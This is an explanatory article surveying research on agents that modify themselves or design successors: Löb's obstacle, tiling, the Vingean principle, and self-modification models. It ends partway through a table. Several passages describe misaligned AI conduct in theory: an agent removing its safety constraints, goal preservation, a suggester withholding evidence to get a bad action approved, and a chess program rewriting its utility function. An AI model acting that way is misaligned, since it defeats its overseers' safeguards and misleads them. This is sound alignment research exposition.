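# How agents that are uncertain about computations can modify themselves and design successors

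## What makes choosing a successor difficult

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is a program that takes in observations and outputs actions, such as a chess engine or the software that steers a robot. Most of the theory concerns agents that act only on the world outside them. But some agents could rewrite their own program, or write and run a program for another agent. To do either sensibly, they would have to judge beforehand whether the new program will act well.

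The subject took shape with Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Much of the later work comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers wanted to understand AI systems that design better AI systems. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, whose paper MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced, wanted an agent's reasoning about its future versions to be reliable even when those versions are far more intelligent than the agent itself. This is difficult because a new program is most useful when it can work out things its designer can't, and the designer will then have trouble predicting what the program will do about them.

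### Predecessors and successors

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) writes it as a function $\pi: O \to A$ from observations to actions. An observation here includes the agent's memory, so an agent that acts differently on Tuesday because of something it saw on Monday still has a single policy.

In the standard theory the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It attaches a number, the utility $u$, to each way $w$ that the world might turn out, multiplies that number by the probability of the outcome given the action, and adds up the products:

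$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\, u(w)$$

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. Its present program will certainly earn 50, and it could install a new one that it believes has a 0.7 probability of earning 80 and will otherwise earn nothing. The new program's expected earnings are 0.7 × 80 = 56, so the agent should install it. The 0.7 is an input to this calculation, and most of the work on successors is about how an agent could arrive at such a probability.

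The predecessor is the agent that makes a choice about another agent's program, and the successor is the agent that then runs that program. They may be the same agent at two different times. A self-modification is an action that changes how the agent itself will choose later. Demski and colleagues formalize this by giving each self-modifying action a list of observation-action pairs that it forces into the policy. Their example is a robot that alters its own circuitry with a soldering iron. Such a robot could wire itself to return to its dock whenever its battery runs low, and it would then return even when it would otherwise have decided not to.

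Building a new agent and rewriting oneself pose the same problem. Suppose a robot writes a program into the memory of a second robot, or into its own. In either case, $P(w \mid a)$ depends on what the program will do with observations that have not arrived yet, and the robot must choose before the program runs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that for an agent that is part of the world, its own future self is just another part of the environment. On their view, even ordinary learning raises the problem, because an agent that learns will later choose in ways that its earlier self could not have spelled out. They allow one practical difference, which is that an agent that builds another from scratch must deal more directly with the problem of conveying its goals.

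### An agent inside the world it acts on

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain why this fits badly with the usual theory. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from his button presses to the pictures on his screen. He can hold the entire game in his head, so he always knows what a given game will do next, though he may not know which game he is playing. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

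Emmy, a robot, lives in the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a full model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so she can alter herself and other things can alter her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

The formal counterpart of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself. The theory gives a clean account of rational choice by making the agent much bigger than any world it has to think about, but an agent choosing a smarter successor has to think about something more capable than itself.

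Emmy decides everything about her successor's design, but once it is running, it is far more intelligent than she is. She has to worry that it might turn against her goals, but Demski and Garrabrant think a more basic problem is that nobody has satisfactorily defined what it would mean for the successor to be on her side.

### Having the code without knowing the output

One assumption that fails for Emmy is logical omniscience, which means that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The ordinary rules of probability require this because they give probability 1 to every logically true statement.

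The statistician Leonard Savage asked how a person should bet on a remote digit of π, a problem the philosopher Ian Hacking later took up. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays $10 if the decimal digit of π at position $10^{100}$ is a 7. The definition of π determines that digit, so a logically omniscient agent gives "the digit is a 7" a probability of either 0 or 1, and buys the ticket only if the digit is a 7. Any other agent has to assign a probability of about one in ten, which makes the ticket worth about a dollar, and so buys it. Savage objected that a person who followed the theory strictly would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize.

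This ignorance differs from ignorance about a die under a cup. Lifting the cup would reveal the die, but the bettor already has all the information needed to work out the digit and lacks only the time to use it. Researchers have mostly called this logical uncertainty. Demski (2024), in *Seeking Collaborators*, thinks "computational uncertainty" would have been clearer, and that name does better describe uncertainty about what a fully specified computation will output.

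A predecessor can be uncertain about its successor's next action in the same way. The successor's source code and what it sees determine the action, just as the definition of π determines the digit. But even with the complete source code and an exact record of what the successor will see, the predecessor may have no idea what the action will be.

Demski and Garrabrant explain why an agent can't, in general, learn mathematics by starting with a range of guesses and ruling out those that proofs refute, as a scientist rules out theories that observations refute. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. So if a computer can handle the agent's range of guesses, none of those guesses is correct, and the agent's beliefs can swing back and forth without settling as it proves more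 theorems.

### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

Lacking the correct hypothesis is a problem outside mathematics too. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as evidence comes in. An environment is realizable if it exactly matches one of those hypotheses, and non-realizable otherwise.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent has only two hypotheses: that it lands heads two thirds of the time, and that it lands heads one third of the time. Every head doubles the odds in favour of "two thirds", and every tail halves them. As the tosses continue, the difference between the number of heads and tails grows arbitrarily large in both directions. The agent therefore alternates forever between being almost certain of one false hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

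When all of an agent's hypotheses are wrong, its predictions suffer less than its actions. Its total prediction loss still stays within a fixed margin of its best hypothesis's loss. But Demski and Garrabrant report that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability, meaning that one of the agent's hypotheses is true.

A world that contains a successor with more computing power than its designer is an especially bad case. If the designer's hypotheses are programs it can run, a hypothesis that matches this world exactly must reproduce the successor's behavior with less computing power. Shortcuts sometimes make this possible, but not always. Suppose a routine could correctly predict the action of any program while running for at most a million steps. The designer could then write a successor that can run for several million steps, uses the routine to predict its own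 action, and does something else. The prediction would be wrong, so no such routine can exist. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road while the construction crew looks at the map and builds the road to prove it wrong.

The argument rules out only a forecaster that works for every program. Many programs are easy to forecast, and a designer could limit itself to those, but it would then lose much of its reason for wanting a smarter successor.

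Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, says in an interview with Filan (*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, 2022) that an agent cannot simulate something in its environment that is simulating the agent. Kosoy says non-realizability causes problems in several cases, including when agents try to modify themselves or construct smarter agents.

How much of the difficulty comes from non-realizability depends on what counts as having a hypothesis. An agent might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions but be able to work out only a few of their consequences. Demski and Garrabrant point out that such an agent could be smaller than its world and still, in a sense, have the right model of it. Its whole difficulty would then be computational uncertainty. But if a hypothesis has to be something the agent can run, the same shortage of computing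 power excludes the true world from its hypotheses.

### The Vingean principle

People can form sensible expectations about things that outthink them. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Deep Blue*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about mathematics and AI alignment, credits it as the first program to outplay the best human of its time. Its programmers could not have foreseen its exact moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could would be able to play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But the programmers knew its goal was to win, and as Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* puts it, they could predict the consequences of its moves better than the moves themselves. As people come to believe a chess program is stronger, they become more confident that it will win but less confident about its next move.

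A reader commenting on the article about the principle objects that a person with enough paper could do all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand, and so predict every move. That is true, but the principle depends on the person having limited time. A person with unlimited time would have no computational uncertainty about π either. The principle also does not hold in games as simple as noughts and crosses, where a beginner with a little practice plays as well as any computer.

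For agents that design agents, the Vingean principle is the requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on the difficulty of writing characters smarter than their author. In the theory of tiling agents the requirement takes a precise form. The successor's observations, internal states and actions may appear in the predecessor's reasoning only inside quantifiers, that is, inside phrases such as "for every". The predecessor may establish that

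$$\forall b\; (\text{the successor takes } b \rightarrow b \text{ is safe})$$

but it may not rest its approval on having worked out that the successor will take action 17 at noon on Thursday. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to planning a drive to an unfamiliar city. The traveller picks the route, doesn't plan every step, and leaves the rest to a later self who will be able to see the road.

MIRI's summary of the paper by Fallenstein and Soares states that expected utility maximization, the usual model of a rational agent, fails to reflect the principle. It fails because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. If such an agent believes that its later self will act rationally, it already knows which policy its later self will follow, so it can check every action in advance. Demski remarks in *Seeking Collaborators* that this makes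 trust easy but is not at all realistic.

### Tiling

A predecessor that trusts its successor has no reason to tamper with it, so researchers define trust as the lack of a preference to modify, which they can try to prove. A property tiles when an agent that has it does not prefer to remove it from its later selves or successors. The word suggests a pattern repeating over time, like tiles across a floor. Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of single moments of decision. One moment of an agent trusts another if the first does not prefer to modify the second when given the opportunity. A property tiles if the agent's earlier moments trust its later ones with respect to modifications that could remove the property.

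Trust in this sense is relative to a stated range of possible modifications, so an agent that leaves itself unchanged when it has two options might rewrite itself when it has two thousand. The phrase "does not prefer" also allows indifference. An agent that is indifferent between keeping a safeguard and dropping it satisfies the definition, and may drop the safeguard arbitrarily. Demski's earlier wording in *Seeking Collaborators* was stricter, requiring the properties to guarantee that any self-modification will leave them unchanged.

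Some attractive properties probably don't tile. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, is an agent that avoids extreme plans by choosing at random from, for example, the best 1 percent of a trusted range of actions. Demski and Garrabrant see no special reason for such an agent to keep that restraint when it improves itself or builds another agent. Demski writes that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, people are in effect fighting it. A property that tiles isn't necessarily good, since an agent with a terrible goal may have every reason to pass that goal on intact.

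### Substitutes for prediction

Researchers have tried several alternatives to working out what the successor will do. In the oldest, the predecessor approves a successor once it has proved that every action the successor might take is acceptable. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to this approach because it restricts what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Other researchers enlarged the class of models to include the agent itself and others like it, using a kind of computation that no physical machine seems able to perform.

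Logical inductors are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. An agent can use these probabilities to express trust in their later values before it knows what those values are. Under updateless decision theory, an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it should have less reason to constrain its later self. An agent can also judge recommendations by track record, testing them as they come in and following those that deliver the reward they promise. Infra-Bayesian agents, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have studied, don't need a true hypothesis. Such an agent uses a set of probability distributions and chooses the option with the best worst-case expected value over the set. If the true environment is in the set, the agent can expect at least that value.

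## Agents that must prove a successor safe

The case for demanding proof that a successor is safe rests on long chains. Suppose an agent will rewrite itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The probability that the goals survive is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{10^9} \approx e^{-1000}$$

which is zero for any practical purpose. Even if the chance of error were one in a billion, the goals would survive only about 37 percent of the time.

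Proofs don't become less reliable this way. If the axioms are true and the rules of inference preserve truth, every theorem is true, no matter how many the agent proves. An axiom might be false, but the agent takes that risk once, not at each rewrite. Yudkowsky makes this argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, though he says he has no hope of absolute safety. Such reliability seems feasible to him because an agent's early rewrites would happen inside a computer chip, which behaves very predictably. He means only some kinds of rewrite, such as changes to the code that represents the agent's goals.

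A chain could also survive if its error rates shrank fast enough. If the first rewrite carries a 1 percent risk and each later one carries a tenth of the previous risk, the total stays below 2 percent. But the agent would need some reason to expect such a decline, and a good average score on a set of test problems doesn't provide one. Test scores can also mislead about later generations. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between the programming benchmark scores of coding agents that edit their own code and the agents' potential for further self-improvement.

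Half of that title comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's earlier design for a self-improving agent. Schmidhuber is also one of Wang's co-authors. A Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting.

### Acting only on proof

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper studies a simple agent of this type. The agent has a goal and a formal system, meaning a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference. It takes an action only if it can prove that the action will either achieve the goal or change nothing. Building another agent counts as an action, so this rule also covers successors.

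Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a version with three parts. A fallback policy gives a default action for each observation, which might simply be to do nothing. A suggester, which can be as clever and as untrustworthy as you like, proposes an action $a$ together with a proof that it is at least as good as the default:

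$$EU(o, a) \ge EU(o, \text{fallback}(o))$$

Here $EU(o,a)$ is the expected utility of taking action $a$ after observing $o$. A verifier checks the proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the default.

The designers can easily convince themselves that this agent does no worse than its fallback policy. The agent either follows that policy or takes an action it has proved to be at least as good, and the designers believe that what the system proves is true. The agent runs into trouble when it tries to use the same argument about a successor.

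### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. The notation $T \vdash \varphi$ means that $T$ proves the sentence $\varphi$. Proofs are finite strings of symbols, so numbers can encode them, and a sentence of arithmetic, written $\Box\varphi$, can express the claim that $T$ proves $\varphi$.

It would be natural to expect that $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, since this only expresses the idea that whatever $T$ proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that $T$ proves this only in the cases where it is useless:

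$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The proof uses three facts about provability. If $T$ proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. $T$ can prove that fact about itself, so $T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$. And $T$ knows that provability carries over implications, so from $\Box(\varphi \to \psi)$ and $\Box\varphi$ it can derive $\Box\psi$. Gödel's method of self-reference then supplies a sentence $L$ that is equivalent, provably in $T$, to "if $L$ is provable, then $\varphi$". Reasoning inside $T$:

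1. $L \to (\Box L \to \varphi)$, by the definition of $L$.
2. $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box\varphi)$, because line 1 is provable and provability carries over implications.
3. $\Box L \to \Box\varphi$, because $\Box L$ already gives $\Box\Box L$.
4. $\Box L \to \varphi$, from line 3 and the assumption that $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$.
5. $L$, because line 4 is exactly what $L$ asserts.
6. $\Box L$, because $T$ has just proved $L$.
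7. $\varphi$, from lines 4 and 6.

If $\varphi$ is the false sentence $0 = 1$, then $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ amounts to "$T$ is consistent". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves that $0 = 1$, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't approve its equal

Suppose that the predecessor and the successor both reason in $T$, and write $\text{safe}(b)$ for "taking action $b$ achieves the goal or changes nothing". By reading the successor's code, the predecessor can prove that the successor acts only on proof:

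$$T \vdash \forall b\; (\text{the successor takes } b \to \Box\,\text{safe}(b))$$

To approve the successor, it has to prove something slightly different:

$$T \vdash \forall b\; (\text{the successor takes } b \to \text{safe}(b))$$

The general way to get from a proof that an action is safe to the conclusion that it is safe is to show that $\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \to \text{safe}(b)$ for every action $b$. But by Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only for actions that it can prove safe outright. If $T$ proved it for every action, $T$ would also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, the agent could then prove that every action is at least as good as the successor's default policy, and therefore that this default is the worst policy possible.

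This is the Löbian obstacle. The predecessor could avoid it by checking the successor's possible actions one at a time, but it would then have to do the successor's thinking in advance, which the Vingean principle is meant to prevent.

The mathematician Nik Weaver gives a version in which the assistant is no smarter than the machine that builds it. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a machine may perform a certain action once it has established a sentence $A$. It builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same formal system, and the assistant reports that it has proved $A$. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly within that system, but it can conclude only that $A$ is provable. It still has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

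Fallenstein and Soares point out that Gödel machines face the same obstacle, because a Gödel machine can't verify a copy of itself that uses the same axioms. They also found another difficulty. Before rewriting itself, the machine must prove that doing so is better than carrying on as a Gödel machine. But it can't prove that its axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, its verifier might accept a proof of anything, and might by luck accept the best possible policy. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any action is strictly better than carrying on.

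Engineers prove properties of programs, and an agent could restrict itself to successors that are easy to analyze. It might group the possible states of the world into a few hundred classes and check every transition between them. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this. But an agent at the start of a long chain would also have to show that its millionth descendant is safe, and it may not be able to understand that descendant's design. So it needs a general argument that each agent builds only safe agents and therefore the last one is safe. The Löbian obstacle blocks the simplest form of that argument.

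### Systems that get weaker

An agent can use a formal system to justify trusting a weaker one. Let $T_1$ be a system $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true. Let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the corresponding axioms about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_7$ can then approve a successor that uses $T_6$, which can approve one that uses $T_5$. Fallenstein and Soares note that after seven rewrites the successor uses $T_0$, and this argument can't justify another rewrite.

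An agent can make the chain as long as it likes by starting with a higher-numbered system, but the chain must still end. This is true even if the agent numbers its systems with Cantor's infinite ordinals, which continue past all the whole numbers, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

The successors also lose mathematical ability. Take any whole number and write it in powers of 2, with the exponents written in powers of 2 as well. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. For most starting numbers this Goodstein sequence becomes enormous, but it always eventually reaches zero. PA can prove this for any particular starting number, but not for all of them at once. Adding axioms which state that whatever PA proves is true makes the general statement provable. A successor that has only PA is therefore worse at mathematics than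 its designer, which defeats much of the purpose of building it.

### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to keep a chain going indefinitely. Both have a price.

In one of them, each system $T_n$ contains PA and can rely on proofs in $T_{n+1}$, so no agent in the chain uses a system weaker than PA. However, $T_0$ is inconsistent if each $T_n$ adds only the obvious axioms $\Box_{n+1}\varphi \to \varphi$, where $\Box_{n+1}$ means "provable in $T_{n+1}$". This is because $T_0$ can show that any of its own proofs becomes a proof in $T_1$ when every index is raised by one. Combined with its axioms about $T_1$, this lets $T_0$ prove $\Box_0\varphi \to \varphi$ for every $\varphi$, which makes it inconsistent.

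So Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attached a condition to the axioms:

$$\psi(n) \to (\Box_{n+1}\varphi \to \varphi)$$

Here $\psi(n)$ states that the number $n$ doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. PA can check this for any particular $n$, so $T_5$ can still rely on $T_6$. But the renumbering argument requires PA to prove $\psi(n)$ for every $n$, which it can't do because that would amount to proving that set theory is consistent. The resulting systems are consistent, but $T_0$ proves that $\psi(n)$ is false for some $n$. An agent using $T_0$ would therefore believe that set theory contains a contradiction, which is an odd belief for an agent chosen for its reliability.

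Fallenstein later removed the false belief by narrowing what each system proves about the next. In his endless sequence of systems, all of which prove only true things, each system proves that the next one is right whenever it proves a statement of the form "for all $\ell$, $\psi(k,\ell)$", where a computer can check each case. Fallenstein and Soares give the example "up to time $\ell$, the AI does not destroy the world". They also show how to fit expected utility into this form when later rewards count for less, so that rewards after a late enough date can add almost nothing. One plan is at least as good as another if, whichever date you choose for each plan, the first plan's rewards up to its date, plus the most that later rewards could add, are at least the second plan's rewards up to its date. A computer can check each of these comparisons with a finite calculation.

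Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their other method parametric polymorphism. All the agents use the same system, $T_\kappa$, which contains a symbol $\kappa$ for some whole number that the system can't identify. Its special axiom is

$$\kappa > 0 \to (\Box\varphi \to \varphi[\kappa - 1])$$

where $\varphi[\kappa-1]$ is $\varphi$ with each $\kappa$ replaced by $\kappa - 1$. Suppose the successor proves that an action is safe for $\kappa$ steps. The predecessor can't conclude that it is safe for $\kappa$ steps, but if $\kappa$ is positive it can conclude that it is safe for $\kappa - 1$.

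Induction shows that $\kappa$ could be any whole number. If $\kappa = 0$, the axiom is vacuously true. If every theorem $\varphi$ of $T_\kappa$ is true when $\kappa = n$, then $\varphi[\kappa-1]$ is true when $\kappa = n+1$, so the axiom also holds for $n+1$. Seen from outside the system, the agent is therefore safe for any finite number of steps. But the agent can't prove that $\kappa$ is positive, and it isn't clear what it would mean for the agent to believe a statement about $\kappa$.

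### Changing what counts as permission

An agent could also act on something weaker than a proof of safety. Weaver's machine could treat "$A$ is provable" as permission to do whatever $A$ permits, which would solve the problem with the assistant. But Weaver shows that this isn't enough, because the machine might prove "either $A$ is true or $A$ is provable", which should permit the action, without being able to prove either part.

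An agent might also prove that every case of a general claim is provable but be unable to prove the claim itself. This happens in any consistent system that contains PA. Let $A(g)$ be the statement that $g$ doesn't encode a proof of $0 = 1$ in the system. If $g$ doesn't encode such a proof, a finite check proves $A(g)$. If $g$ does, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including $A(g)$. This argument can be formalized in the system, so the system proves that every $A(g)$ is provable. It can't prove that $A(g)$ holds for every $g$, because that would prove its own consistency.

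Loosening the rule carelessly can make it allow every action, including unsafe ones. Suppose an action counts as acceptable if it is safe or if the agent can prove it acceptable. Then, by definition, any action that is provably acceptable is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that every action is acceptable.

Weaver adds a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. The system can infer "$A$ is assertible" from $A$, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. It also drops the law of excluded middle for statements about assertibility, so it doesn't assume that each statement either is assertible or isn't. With these restrictions, the system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. If the machine is allowed to act when $A$ is assertible, its difficulties disappear. For example, it can derive that $A$ is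 assertible from "$A$ or $A$ is provable", because this follows from each half.

Weaver also proves that if the original arithmetical axioms are true, the extended system never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible. So this kind of permission is reliable for claims about arithmetic. But the machine cannot in general infer that an assertible sentence is true, so its designers have to decide that assertibility is good enough to act on.

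### A successor no worse than its predecessor

*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), by the pseudonymous cousin_it, reduces the problem to a game. A program $X$ is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or, given the source code of a program $Y$, whether it accepts $Y$ as its successor. $X$ wins if it answers yes to chocolate, as do all the successors it accepts, all the successors they accept, and so on. The programs can find out whether PA proves any given sentence.

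A program can win by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies of itself, but neither rule is much use to an agent that wants to improve. A program that accepts a successor $Y$ when PA proves that $Y$ wins is more flexible, but it rejects itself because of the Löbian obstacle.

It is tempting to ask for a relative guarantee, and accept $Y$ if PA proves "if $X$ wins, then $Y$ wins". This program accepts everything, and Löb's theorem explains why. By the definition of winning, if $X$ wins then so does every successor that $X$ accepts. PA can therefore prove:

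$$X \text{ accepts } Y \to (X \text{ wins} \to Y \text{ wins})$$

But "$X$ accepts $Y$" means that PA proves the statement in brackets. PA has therefore proved that if this statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves the statement itself, so $X$ accepts $Y$ even if $Y$ hates chocolate.

The rule that works counts the steps to a loss. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. Write $S(P, n)$ for "$P$ can't lose within $n$ steps". The program $X$ always says yes to chocolate, and accepts $Y$ exactly when

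$$\text{PA} \vdash \forall n\; (S(X,n) \to S(Y,n))$$

To show that $X$ wins, we prove $S(X,n)$ for every $n$. $S(X,1)$ is true because $X$ takes the chocolate. Suppose that $S(X,n)$ is true, and let $Y$ be any program that $X$ accepts. PA has proved that $S(X,n)$ implies $S(Y,n)$, and what PA proves is true, so $S(Y,n)$ is true. No successor that $X$ accepts can lose within $n$ steps, and $X$ takes the chocolate, so $X$ can't lose within $n+1$ steps. By induction, $X$ never loses.

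$X$ accepts itself, because $S(X,n) \to S(X,n)$ is trivially true. It also accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. The Löbian collapse doesn't happen this time. Accepting $Y$ only guarantees that $S(X,n+1)$ implies $S(Y,n)$, whereas the rule requires the same $n$ on both sides, so the definition no longer gives PA a proof that provability implies truth. Parametric polymorphism relies on a similar difference of one step, between $\kappa$ and $\kappa - 1$.

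The induction assumes that PA's theorems are true, which $X$ can't prove in PA. PA can't prove that $X$ wins, because such a proof would also prove that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and $X$ would accept a program that refuses chocolate. When $X$ accepts its copy, it has established only that the copy is no worse than itself. This is a useful guarantee if the first program is sound, but if it has a flaw, the rule allows successors with the same flaw.

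James Payor, in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), uses the same game but asks for a different kind of proof. Call a program good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good:

$$\text{good}(X) \leftrightarrow X \text{ takes chocolate} \land \forall Y\,(X \text{ accepts } Y \to \Box\,\text{good}(Y))$$

The program takes the chocolate and accepts $Y$ whenever $\Box\,\text{good}(Y)$. For this program, the second half of the definition becomes "if $Y$ is provably good, then $Y$ is provably good". The program can prove that, so it proves itself good and accepts itself. It shows that each future successor will come with a proof of safety when it is accepted, but not that the successor will be safe.

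If the proofs are sound, every program in the chain takes the chocolate. But Payor calls the method brittle. The program would reject a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because approving it would mean concluding that the proof of goodness actually exists, which is the original problem.

### The procrastination paradox

In the chocolate game, the only requirement is that programs never take a certain action, refusing. A different problem arises when an agent must take an action at some point but it doesn't matter when.

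Suppose an agent wants someone to press a certain button, now or later. It can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next moment. In Fallenstein and Soares's account, the agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, then at the next moment it will either press it or have a sound argument that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it can safely wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment, so it never presses the button.

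An agent that could prove its own system sound could turn this reasoning into a valid formal proof, and would wait forever. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete the proof, so it falls back on its default and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore regard the Löbian obstacle as how set theory avoids the paradox, and warn that a good solution must not bring the paradox back. They also point out that the informal reasoning doesn't depend on formal proof. A probabilistic system that Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to get around the obstacle has almost the same paradox.

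A commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* questions whether there is a problem to solve, because the agents' reasoning is an induction without a base case. Each agent relies on the next, but nothing establishes that any of them will act. If the chain has to end, because the universe is finite or because the first agent built in a limit, then some agent presses the button. For example, an agent could carry a counter that starts at 100 and falls by one with each delay. The agent that finds it at zero would have no successor left to rely on.

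That correctly identifies the mistake, and the counter works well for a button. It doesn't help an agent that wants to justify an unlimited number of rewrites, because the counter allows only a fixed number, like the seven that $T_7$ permits. Fallenstein's endless sequence of systems avoids the paradox because the systems establish one another's reliability only for claims that an event at a single moment could refute, such as "the AI never destroys the world". This excludes the claim that somebody will eventually press the button, which isn't refuted if the button is still unpressed on a given day.

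### What a proof covers

Proof is useful for a smarter successor mainly because the verifier doesn't need to be smart. The suggester, which proposes actions and proofs, could be far more intelligent than the designer and quite untrustworthy, but in the logical setting the worst it could do is fail to offer a useful proof. The designer can therefore certify that every action will meet a stated condition without knowing what the actions will be.

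Finding the proofs used to be the hard part, but machines have become much better at it. In *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Max Tegmark reports that AI systems asked to write formally verified code succeeded 82 percent of the time in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Rust and 27 percent in Lean. A program of about 300 lines of Python can check the resulting proofs.

But a proof covers only the condition that someone wrote down. A commenter on *Provably safe AI worldview and projects* worries that a design will be proved safe, and then either the proof or the formal definition of "safe" will turn out to be wrong. This happens often in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to define security. The argument that the risk doesn't grow with each rewrite still holds, but a mistake in the original definition affects every successor in the chain.

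The proof also depends on a description of the world. Fallenstein and Soares assume that the agent has a definition of expected utility that covers its environment, and that it can prove a given action would install the new program. They think formal logic suits source code much better than the physical world. For example, a proof that a robot's program never orders the arm to hit anyone doesn't rule out the arm hitting someone because of a loose bolt.

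Requiring a successor to be provably better also doesn't determine which successor to choose. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff imagine an agent built to save humanity from an asteroid, whose default is to do nothing. If it switches to the first plan that it can prove is an improvement, it might save a thousand people and then shut itself down, and everyone else would die. An agent that accepts any plan above a fixed threshold may fall far short of what it could have achieved, but computing the best plan is usually impossible.

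Finally, the protection against an untrustworthy suggester disappears when the agent has to weigh evidence, because new information can change a probability but can't invalidate a proof. Suppose an agent accepts any free bet worth at least 40 on average, and its suggester offers one that pays 100 if a coin landed heads and nothing if it landed tails. Given the agent's evidence, the bet is worth 50, so the verifier approves it. If the suggester has seen that the coin landed tails, it can get a worthless bet approved by keeping quiet. Yudkowsky acknowledges in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* that separating the suggester from the verifier won't work for agents that maximize expected utility. Such agents may have less need of proof, however. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

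## Enlarging the agent's model until it contains the agent

If none of an agent's hypotheses matches a world that contains the agent, one response is to add hypotheses until one does, and keep the ordinary Bayesian theory. Researchers who take this approach ignore how much computation their agents need, so the agents can't run on any real machine. They want to know what ideal reasoning about oneself would look like, in the hope that real machines can approximate it. This section draws mainly on three papers, all co-authored by Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI.

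### An ideal agent that can rewrite its goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will normally protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into theorems and found cases where it fails.

In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, for example by moving a knight. The other part sets the policy the agent will follow from the next step on. In a variant, it sets the agent's next utility function instead, and the agent then follows a policy optimal for that function. The agent can make any change at any step without penalty. To stay unchanged, it chooses its current policy again.

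What the agent does with this power depends on how it values actions. A realistic agent, in the paper's terms, maximizes

$$Q_t(h,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $u_t$ is the utility of the next step according to the agent's present utility function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The last term, $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$, is the value of everything after that step, still according to the present utility function, if the agent then follows the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that the action installs. An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep following its present policy, whatever the action installs. A hedonistic agent assumes this too, but scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.

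Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that earns rewards between 0 and 1. It finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the program earns 0.6 per step on average. After the change, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another, so suppose it plays carelessly and earns only 0.1 per step.

| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of making the change |
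|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

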